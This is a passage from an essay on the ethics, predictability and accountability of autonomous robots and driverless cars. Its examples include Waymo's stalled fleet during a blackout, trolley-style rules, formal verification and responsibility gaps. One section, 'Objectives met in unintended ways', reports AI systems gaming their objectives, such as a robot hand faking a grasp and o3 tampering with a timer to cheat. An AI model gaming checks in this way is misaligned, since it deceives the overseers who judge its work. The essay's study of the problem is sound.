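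In the second event, by contrast, the cars stayed still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm the safest choice, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the company could not keep up with these requests.

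The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A little after 7 p.m., Waymo announced that it had suspended its service (Mission Local, 2025). It also told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in waves.

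Asking a person for help works well if cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,500 cars normally make a total of 30 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to answer, so one person can handle them all. If the traffic lights fail, and each car passes five dark signals an hour and asks for help at one in ten, the fleet makes 750 requests an hour, enough to keep 25 people busy without a break. Testing one car at one dark junction wouldn't reveal the staffing shortage.

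Each car's decision to wait may have been sensible, since entering a dark junction without confirmation is risky. Together, the waiting cars obstructed an ambulance, and a rule about one car's collisions doesn't cover that harm. A rulebook could treat blocking an emergency route as worse than crossing a junction slowly without confirmation, but the car would need to detect that it was on such a route. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

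The hospital should expect similar trouble from the corridor robot. A robot that freezes when the lights go out may be harmless on an ordinary night, but if it freezes in a doorway during a fire, nobody can push a bed past it.

### Rules for unavoidable harm

In the rarest kind of infeasible situation, somebody will get hurt whatever the robot does. Germany was early to adopt rules for cars in this position. A government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that software must not choose between people by personal features such as age or sex, and must not offset victims against one another. It thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to require driverless cars to put human life above property and animals, and to forbid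 them from weighing lives by personal characteristics when a danger to human life is unavoidable.

The ban on using personal characteristics rules out the kind of choice posed by the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should hit. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, by Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, describes one of its dilemmas, in which the car must hit either two men and two children crossing on red or three elderly people and one man crossing on green. By 2018 the experiment had collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

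A utilitarian could object that the German ban sometimes results in more years of life lost, because it forbids a car to favor a child over a man of ninety. One reply is that everyone's life has equal worth however much of it remains. Another is that a car can't reliably judge people's ages in the moment before a crash.

Gerdes now bases his answer, developed with colleagues at Ford, on the duty of care that road users owe each other. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that a driverless car should obey traffic law unless it has to break it to avoid a collision. If a cyclist suddenly enters its lane and there is no oncoming traffic, the car may cross a double yellow line. If there is oncoming traffic, the car must stay in its lane and do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else. People who follow the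 rules would then have nothing to fear from such cars.

This is stricter than his earlier work with Thornton, which let a car weigh traffic laws against making progress. Taken literally, the stricter approach would keep the car waiting behind the obstacle wherever the law forbids passing, because the car can avoid a collision by staying put.

Duty of care also gives an answer that is hard to accept when innocent people are travelling with the person who broke the rules. Suppose a bus with 30 passengers runs a red light, and the car can avoid it only by hitting a lone driver who is obeying the law. The passengers have done nothing wrong, but Gerdes's rule still protects the lone driver. Gerdes replies that a car can't determine how bad each collision would be, so the claim that swerving would do less harm is usually a guess, and he doesn't see why someone outside the conflict should suffer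 because of that guess.

### Lawlor's argument against swerving

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar conclusion from invented cases. He assumes for the sake of argument that a bystander should divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but still argues that a car should not swerve if doing so would put anyone else at risk.

In Lawlor's first case, seven people are waiting to cross a road. One runs across and gets clear of the car's lane. Five follow too late, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can't stop in time, so it must hit the five, swerve right into the first runner, or swerve left into the person on the pavement. Almost everyone finds swerving left worse than swerving right, even though each would kill one person. Lawlor explains this by saying that the pavement is a safe space. He extends the idea to anyone who is somewhere they're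 allowed to be, which includes the first runner. If cars swerved to save the most people, the five would in effect have caused her death by following her.

Lawlor's argument doesn't depend on whether the pedestrians are to blame. In another case, a freak wind blows two pedestrians into the road, and he still thinks the car must not mount the pavement to avoid them. A car can detect where the pavement is but not whether someone stepped, fell or was pushed into its path, so his rule is relatively easy to program. He counts the inside of the car as a safe space too, so the car shouldn't drive off a cliff to save pedestrians who have run in front of it.

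These safe spaces work as side constraints. They limit what the car may do but don't require it to protect everyone inside them. If another vehicle is veering towards people on the pavement, Lawlor's car shouldn't block it at the risk of its own passenger's life.

The rule's drawback is clearest in a case that Lawlor adapts from two of his opponents. A truck suddenly appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger has a 40% chance of dying. That is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8 expected deaths. If the car swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying, which is 0.01 expected deaths. Lawlor says that the car shouldn't swerve, even though staying in the lane leads to 180 times as many expected deaths.

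Lawlor compares the car to a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent. The procedure has a 1% chance of killing the man, and medical ethics clearly forbids it. Lawlor accepts that the car may impose a negligible risk on the pedestrian, but he thinks a negligible risk must be far below 1%. He doesn't give a figure. He leaves it to his opponents to explain why the rules should be less strict for a car than for a surgeon.

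The opponents could start by pointing out that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the truck case would have a 30% chance of dying if the car stayed in its lane and about a 0.2% chance if it swerved, so she would want it to swerve. But the same reasoning supports the surgeon, since anyone might one day need an organ. The opponents therefore need another difference between the cases. For example, they could argue that road users already accept some risk from other people's emergency manoeuvres, whereas patients who come for a check-up don't accept surgery. A pedestrian who never travels by car might not find this convincing.

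Errors in the car's estimates give Lawlor's rule only limited support. Even if the pedestrian were certain to die, swerving would kill one person, compared with an expected 1.8 deaths from staying in the lane. If the risk to the pedestrian is 1%, staying in the lane has the lower expected death toll only when fewer than 1 in 180 such alarms involve a real truck. A company could measure its rate of false alarms, and a utilitarian might accept Lawlor's rule for a car with poor sensors but not for one with good sensors.

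### Who ranks the rules

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think much of this debate starts from the wrong question. A driver whose brakes fail has to ask what she should do about other people's interests, which is a moral question. A car doesn't ask itself this, and the people who regulate its software have to decide what they want as a community and how to get it, which is a political question. On this view, good rules for cars are those that best promote the ends the community has chosen and ranked.

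Censi and colleagues want nationwide regulations, based on public discussion, to decide which rules take priority when they conflict. But politics probably cannot replace ethics here. A community could vote to have cars spare taxpayers before tourists, and the obvious objection would be moral.

The hospital faces a smaller version of the same decision. The robot's engineers can work out how far it will be from the patient, what it will hit and how long it will block the fire door. But they have no special authority to decide which of these matters most, so patients, nurses and the fire officer should help rank them before the hospital uses the robot in its corridors.

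## Which design is easier to predict?

A robot can be predictable in three senses. Its designers may be able to prove that it will never do certain things. They may be able to forecast what it will do in a given situation. And a patient who meets it in a corridor may be able to anticipate its next move without knowing its cost function.

A robot can be predictable to its designers but not to the people it meets. The robot whose multiplier rose and fell with its recent risks squeezed past exactly one patient in ten. Its designers could forecast every move from its last few meetings, but a patient couldn't tell whether it would squeeze past her. With a shield around a learned policy, designers can prove that the robot will stay out of forbidden states, even if they can't forecast what it will do in the permitted ones. Constraints help most with this kind of proof, and less with forecasts by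 designers or patients.

### How far an error changes the decision

With ordinary medicine, the maximising robot switches from passing to waiting when it estimates the risk of a fall at more than 2 in 1,000. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, an estimate slightly more than double that is enough to make it wait. The constrained robot, whose limit is 1 in 10,000, would pass only if it underestimated the same risk at least tenfold.

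Suppose the robot's errors in estimating risk, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of its estimates between half and double the true risk. The table shows how often each robot would squeeze past.

| True risk of a fall | Maximising, ordinary medicine | Maximising, urgent medicine | Constrained, either medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
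| 1 in 1,000 | 84% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% | under 0.1% |

With ordinary medicine, the constrained robot is much easier to predict than the maximising robot at a risk of 1 in 1,000, but much harder at 1 in 10,000, where it switches between actions. Any robot that chooses between two actions using a noisy estimate will be erratic near its switching point. The constrained robot has the advantage that its switching point doesn't depend on how urgent the errand is, so the hospital can publish it. To predict the maximising robot, a nurse would also need to know how badly the patient needs the medicine.

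The limit is less useful for predicting what the robot will do instead. Once it has ruled out squeezing past, it compares waiting, which has a penalty of 3, with a detour, which has a penalty of 4, just as the maximising robot would. It chooses to wait, but would take the detour if the wait were slightly longer.

The patient can't see either robot's estimate, so a published limit of 1 in 10,000 is no use to her. She could use a rule about something visible, such as a half-metre gap or a maximum speed. A maximising robot could be easy to predict too, if its designers penalised sudden changes of direction heavily enough.

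### Proving that a robot follows its rules

Barrier functions and shields can keep a robot's movements within limits. Engineers can also try to prove that its decisions follow an ethical rule. One method is model checking, in which a program tests whether a stated property holds in every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the program returns the failing case as a counterexample.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied this to the robot that tried to keep others from driving into a hole. Their model checker needed a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

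Researchers proved that a robot always reached its own goal. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into a hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They instead proved the weaker result that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

They also used the model to calculate exact probabilities for the grid. The first person never fell into the hole, and the second fell in about 72% of the time. These figures differed greatly from the results with physical robots, largely because the grid was so crude. The simulated robot could cross it in a single step, and always began by moving to the far corner, which left the hole between the robot and the second person.

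Next, they checked the decision-making component alone. They offered it four actions, each of which could lead to any, all or none of four bad outcomes, such as a person falling into the hole. That gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. In every combination, the component chose an action that it predicted would leave a person in the hole only when all the other actions would do so too. But it looks only one action ahead, so the robot could still choose a harmless action that leaves it with only bad options afterwards.

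*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proved a similar result for a program that picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". One case was an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harming people as worst, followed in order by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. The model checker tried every combination of four landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available.

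Whether the program acts ethically depends heavily on whether those beliefs are true. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a separate planner gives the program each plan already labelled with the principles it affects. If the planner labels a field full of people as empty, the aircraft may land on them without contradicting the proof. The program also reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, and its designers assume that other tests have shown that it normally operates ethically.

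### From the grid to a real robot

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues went further in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) and checked the ethical component of a physical robot. The robot was a Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons used, and it followed Asimov's laws in order of priority. A second Nao played a person who might walk towards a dangerous object. The first Nao could stop the second by getting in its way.

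When the robot had two tasks to choose between, the checker covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute for each law. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. They got an answer only by assuming that if the robot judged task A safer than B, and B safer than C, it would also judge A safer than C. The model then had about 1.7 million states, and each law took 64 to 76 hours to check. They argue that three tasks are enough to verify the component, although the robot compared five in some of their experiments.

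The sensing was also much better than a hospital could expect. Four cameras around the arena tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, so the robot never had to work out from its own sensors where anyone was. To stop small errors from changing its decisions, Bremner and colleagues had the robot treat two options as equally safe if both would keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger. This stops it from switching back and forth between options that leave the person 1.6 and 1.9 metres from danger, though it can still do so if one of the distances is very close to 1.5 metres.

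Bremner and colleagues claim to show only that a robot acts for the right reasons, given its information. They accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. They suggest adding a monitor that compares the assumptions behind the proof with what is happening, so that the robot can react if it leaves the conditions the engineers checked.

The model being checked can also differ from the program. Bremner and colleagues checked a model that software had extracted from the robot's code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a programming language whose checker examines the code that the robot will actually run. Engineers run the checker before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down. Other researchers are extending the range of situations they can check. *Formal Raising*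 (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check its behaviour as its surroundings change.

None of this requires a constrained robot, since a maximising robot could also be one that never picks an option when a less harmful one is available. Bremner and colleagues did find an explicit ranking easier to verify than an earlier version that scored actions with a formula, but this was partly because the earlier code was entangled with the rest of the program. The better argument for constraints is that proofs about them are more informative. If engineers prove that the robot never plans to come within half a metre of a patient, a hospital knows what to expect. It learns little from a proof that the robot always picks the option with the highest expected value, unless it also knows the values and trusts the estimates.

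Even a perfect proof covers only the written rule. The smart home that refused to evacuate its occupants would have passed a check that it followed the doctrine of double effect. Dennis and Fisher think formal proof may not currently be possible for machines that learn their ethics entirely from data. But a robot that learns explicit rules from its users could recheck itself against standard scenarios after each change, and raise an alarm when the users' preferences produce something most people would reject.

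### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a small change can completely alter a robot's behaviour. Two Nao robots played a version of a shell game. One acted as a person who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, her assistant, knew the answer.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where each action would leave both players, on the assumption that the person would follow its advice. It then scored each player's result with the formula

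*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the player's final distance from the wrong button in metres. A player who ends up at the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away from it scores almost 1. A single line of code determined whose score the assistant maximised.

| Assistant | What it maximises | Person heads for the correct button | Person heads for the wrong button |
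|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's score | Doesn't interfere | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive assistant gained nothing by misleading the person. It used the same predictions as the helpful assistant, including the prediction that she would trust it.

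Nallur similarly points out that a typing error could reverse the priorities of another robot that uses a scoring formula. Constrained robots could have this problem too. Vanderelst and Winfield didn't test one, but if an engineer reversed the inequality in a rule about keeping half a metre away, the robot would have to stay closer than that. If the limits are in a separate runtime filter, though, a mistake in the objective doesn't change them. A robot that had become aggressive by accident would also fail a check that it always picks the least harmful option.

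These defences work less well against someone who wants an aggressive robot, since that person can remove the filter and skip the check. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before they could operate. They doubted this would deter determined designers or hackers, and concluded that preventing misuse would take legislation.

### Objectives met in unintended ways

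A robot that learns can surprise its designers even if nobody changes its code, because it learns whatever behavior scores well. Researchers at Google DeepMind rewarded a simulated arm for raising the underside of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In a 2017 experiment by researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged a simulated robot hand from video clips, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

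More capable software still does this. In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. Asked to make a program faster, it tampered with the timer. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Both findings are about software rather than physical robots, but many new robots use language models to plan their work.

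Constraints can have the same problem if the robot learns to satisfy them. Suppose the corridor robot measures its distance from patients with sensors on its front, and training penalises it whenever the measured gap is below half a metre. It could avoid every penalty by driving past people backwards. A hard constraint on the same measurement wouldn't help, because the fault is in the measurement. Designers can predict what a learned policy will do only by testing it in many situations, and the loophole may not appear in any of them.

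### When people exploit a predictable machine

Predictability has a drawback even when everything works. Nallur points out that the designer of a rule-based machine must decide in advance which rules to include, so the machine will struggle with situations the designer didn't foresee. The driverless cars that stalled in San Francisco's power cut are an example.

People can also take advantage of a machine that always yields. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study crossings without traffic signals, where pedestrian and driver play a version of chicken. A pedestrian has some reason to hold back when the driver is human, but according to the summary of the model in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, she crosses in front of a self-driving car because she knows it will follow the law and won't be drunk or distracted.

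Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian gains 1 unit by crossing first and loses 10,000 if she is hit. She benefits from stepping out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 10,000. She would therefore wait for a human driver if 1 in 1,000 of them would fail to stop, but cross in front of a self-driving car if only 1 in 100,000 would.

This assumes she can tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* also discusses this assumption. If she can't tell them apart and half the cars have human drivers, her risk is about 1 in 2,000 and she waits. With these figures, she would step out in front of every car only if fewer than about 9% had human drivers.

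In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagines the centres of Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. He also sees a benefit, since streets where pedestrians can safely assert themselves may encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. Whether the car's caution is a defect depends partly on who should have priority.

Some drivers may already behave as the model suggests. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. One driver's account proves little, but Waymo has also changed its cars. Bindley's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars that used to let everybody in but had begun to bend traffic laws and drive less patiently around pedestrians. electrive's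 *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) mentions illegal U-turns and cars that slow down at stop signs without fully stopping. Waymo's product director, Chris Ludwick, said the company made the cars more assertive because overly passive ones can disrupt traffic.

The change makes the cars harder for others to predict, at least for a while, since a driver who has learned that a Waymo will always wait may now be wrong. It doesn't require Waymo to weaken any ban on collisions, but Millard-Ball's pedestrians exploit that ban. If they know that a car will stop rather than hit them, they can step in front of it however assertively it drives.

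A hospital has an easier solution if porters in a hurry keep cutting in front of the corridor robot. It can fit the robot with a flashing light for urgent deliveries and tell staff to give way when the light is on, as drivers do for an ambulance. Patients wouldn't have to give way, and the robot would still stop for anyone who didn't.

### Who asks for predictability anyway

The case for requiring predictability is strongest for weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also urged them to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, and to limit the targets, duration and area of use of the rest. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to judge whether an attack is proportionate, which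 they can hardly do without knowing roughly where and when a weapon will strike.

Proving that a robot obeys a few prohibitions would not satisfy this demand. Engineers might prove that a weapon never fires at a vehicle it has classified as an ambulance, but the commander would still need to predict what it will fire at and how often it will misclassify ambulances.

States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In 2023, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

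In the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude language models, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules, because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. But it thinks firm rules make most sense when errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, when the model's own judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

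The last reason is compatible with the example of the pedestrians, who exploit a car's firm rule, because the two cases differ in what people want from the machine. The pedestrians want the car to yield, and the rule guarantees that it will. Someone who wants a language model's help with a biological weapon needs the model to act, which a firm rule against helping prevents no matter what argument the person makes.

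Anthropic's constitution has a short list of such rules, called hard constraints. They are side constraints on Claude's own actions, and Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing. The corridor robot can't rely on inaction in the same way, because even staying still can break its half-metre rule.

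## Who answers for the harm that a robot does?

Suppose the corridor robot squeezes past a patient, and she falls and breaks her hip. She may want to blame someone, which is fair only if that person did wrong and had no good excuse. She may want compensation, which depends on legal liability and does not always require anyone to be at fault. She may also want someone to explain why the robot squeezed past her.

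The hospital's insurer could pay her in full without anyone accepting blame or explaining their actions. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish blame from the duty to explain one's actions, which people owe each other and public bodies owe citizens. They also include engineers' and managers' duty to prevent harm, and think that paying victims automatically could weaken people's sense of this duty.

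### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He holds that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The user of an ordinary machine can learn from its instructions what it will do, which gives her control of it. Similarly, someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

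Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns in use. Matthias imagines a later version of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, that learns to save battery power by galloping and then collides with a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

The size of the gap depends on the design. Matthias says that if a machine stores its knowledge as explicit rules, people can inspect and correct them. They can only test a neural network from outside, and if it keeps learning, the tests soon go out of date. The corridor robot's written limit or cost function therefore leaves a much smaller gap than a learned policy would.

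Matthias doesn't accept statistics as an answer because, he says, knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. This is a demanding standard, since a drug company also knows only how often its drug harms people and can still be responsible for selling it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

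- The programmers may have warned the buyers of the weapon's limits. If it really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, he didn't control the choice.
- The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

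*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's conclusion that one can insist on holding the officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but only by sometimes blaming him for actions he could not control. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he considers it wrong to use these weapons.

Matthias's argument applies to any machine whose behavior people can't predict, while Sparrow's applies only to one that chooses for itself and yet can't be blamed. It is doubtful that any robot fits Sparrow's description. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that machines only run algorithms, without understanding what the numbers mean, and so make no moral decisions. If so, the people who build and use the corridor robot can't pass the blame to it.

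The people and organisations behind a robot might pass responsibility for harm to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations had this problem long before learning machines. The behaviour of an automated car may depend on its driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, data from thousands of other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Each might have a reasonable excuse for a crash that they could have prevented together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

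### Accepting the risk in advance

The obvious reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the result. The hospital's managers know that a robot working at its risk limit will cause about seven falls a year, so they can answer for the decision to use it without knowing which patients it will knock over. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the same of a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon, or a car company's manager who puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They are less sure about the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

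This reply works only for risks that somebody foresaw or should have foreseen. It would not cover the galloping dog if its makers had tested it carefully and had no reason to expect it to gallop.

Knowingly taking a risk isn't always wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that compares robots to bridges. If a bridge collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for robots if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets engineers decide what is good enough. Courts similarly used to rely on doctors to say whether another doctor had been negligent, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be unreasonable or self-interested.

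Institutions can also settle in advance who will answer for a machine. Schulzke replies to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem. A hospital could similarly name a director who agrees to answer for everything the robot does. Patients would know whom to ask, and the director would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before signing. If a patient fell, the director could owe the patient an explanation and the hospital could owe the patient money, but whether the director was to blame would still depend on whether she had been careless.

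A more radical idea is to make the robot itself a legal person that owes compensation. The European Parliament suggested considering this in 2017. Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to the deodand, an old English rule under which an owner who was not at fault could still lose an animal or object that had done harm. He notes that owners could use the robot to avoid liability, and that the robot might have nothing to pay with. For a robot with a fixed program, he finds a compelling case for holding its manufacturer, owner or user liable.

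### Tracing control through the design

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems*, try to prevent the gap through design. They set two conditions for keeping a machine under meaningful human control even when nobody is steering it.

The tracing condition requires that people can always trace what the machine did back to at least one person who helped to design or operate it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, an engineer who was asleep when the robot knocked a patient over may still be responsible, because he chose its risk limit while fully aware of what might happen.

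The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. A well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, so it gave correct answers only until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, a robot that slowed down for frail patients only because they usually wore hospital gowns would fail to slow down for one wearing a coat.

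A constrained robot can do well on tracing but badly on tracking. Someone at Waymo decided how its cars should behave at dark traffic lights, but the cars that blocked an ambulance weren't responding to the reason that mattered most. A maximising robot can take more reasons into account, but its decisions may be harder to trace to a person because they depend on many weights that different people may have chosen.

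Meeting both conditions doesn't make a robot good. A robot could respond perfectly to the reasons of a designer who wanted to hurt people. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons should count. The nurse may want the medicine quickly, while the patient in the corridor wants the robot to keep its distance.

### What an investigator can recover

Suppose an investigator has a complete log of the seconds before the fall. What she can learn from it depends on the design.

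If the robot had to keep half a metre away and the log shows a gap of 42 centimetres, it broke the rule. The next questions are who chose the rule and why the filter failed to enforce it. Reed and colleagues describe a similar contrast in traffic law. Prosecutors only have to prove what the car did for some offences, such as speeding, but for careless driving a court has to compare the car's behaviour with what a careful and competent driver would have done.

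A limit on risk doesn't give such a clear answer. Suppose the robot logged an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000, below its limit of 1 in 10,000. By its own calculation it obeyed the rule. One fall can't show that the estimate was wrong, but a year's records might. Even if all 73,000 passes had been exactly at the limit, the chance of 20 or more falls would be only about 1 in 13,000. If there were 20, the investigator could be fairly sure that the robot was underestimating the danger.

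With the maximising robot, she can calculate from the weights in the log that it would have waited if its designers had given a fall a weight above 2,000 units instead of 1,000. That explanation is unusually precise, but it is awkward to give in court, where the patient's lawyer can ask who decided that a broken hip was only 333 times as bad as a short wait.

The law sometimes weighs harms in this way. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. On the hospital's figures, waiting would have added 2 units of delay to prevent an expected harm of 1, so the robot wasn't negligent by this test. But people may still find the calculation appalling. In the 1970s, Ford gave the American safety regulator an analysis that weighed deaths from fuel fires, valued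 at about $200,000 each, against an improvement costing $11 per vehicle. The $200,000 figure came from the regulator's own work, but the document became a symbol of corporate callousness.

A constrained robot may only hide the trade-off. When the medicine is ordinary, its limit of 1 in 10,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 20,000 units for a fall, but a lawyer would not find that penalty in the code. The engineers who wrote the cost function have stated the trade-off more openly, and this might count against them.

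Reed and colleagues suggest that elected legislators, after public consultation, should set the function that determines how automated vehicles balance risks. After a crash, the manufacturer could defend itself by showing that its car had followed this function. The weight given to an injury would then be a public decision that voters could change, which seems a better defence than saying that a few engineers had chosen it.

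An investigator may find neither a rule nor a numerical weight in a learned policy. She can replay the recorded images with a linen trolley edited out and see whether the robot now slows down. This might identify what triggered the movement, but not a reason that anybody had for it. If the robot has kept learning since the fall, she needs a saved copy of the earlier policy for this test. She can still investigate what people did, including which behaviour they rewarded in training, how they tested the robot, and who approved it.

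| Design | What a complete log can show | What people may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Whether the robot came too close | Whether the distance was well chosen |
| Limit on risk | Whether the estimate was within the limit | Whether the estimate and the limit were sound |
| Cost function | The price of a fall, and what price would have changed the action | Whether the price and the estimate were acceptable |
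| Learned policy | Which inputs changed the action, if engineers saved that version | Whether anyone should have foreseen it |

Tasioulas finds it hard to justify permitting robots whose behaviour nobody can trace to its causes. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that explainable software is not enough by itself. A few experts might reconstruct a decision months later without showing that anyone could have foreseen it. A manager who knew the robot was unpredictable can also be to blame, even if nobody works out why it moved.

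### Keeping every rule

Rules make it easier to check whether a robot did what its designers intended, but a firm whose robot follows every rule may still have chosen bad rules. The corridor robot could follow its half-metre rule while forcing patients against the wall, or stay within its risk limit on every pass and still knock people over each year.

A firm that writes its own rules also has an incentive to choose rules it can easily keep. If the hospital judges its supplier by the number of breaches, the supplier may prefer a rule about how far the robot stays from patients to a rule against frightening them. A log with no breaches would then make the robot look safer than it is.

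Breaking a rule does not always show that someone did wrong, either. British law forbids driving on the pavement, but Reed and colleagues note that it excuses a driver who proves that he did so to save a life. An investigator has to weigh risks and benefits to decide whether a breach was justified or, if there was no breach, whether the rules were good enough. The constraint makes the robot's conduct easier to judge, but the people who chose the constraint are about as hard to judge as those who chose the weights.

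### Recorders and safety cases

Working out who is responsible for a harm requires good records. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry a device like an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. For the corridor robot, this could include its estimate of the patient's position, the actions it considered, the score it gave each one, any rule that excluded an action, and its software version.

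A recorder can only store what the robot computes. A constrained robot can record the limit behind its choice, and a maximising robot can record the costs, but a network that turns images directly into movements may have nothing similar to record. An independent investigator must also be able to demand the recorder's contents. In hospitals, the recordings would raise privacy problems because they would show patients in their nightclothes.

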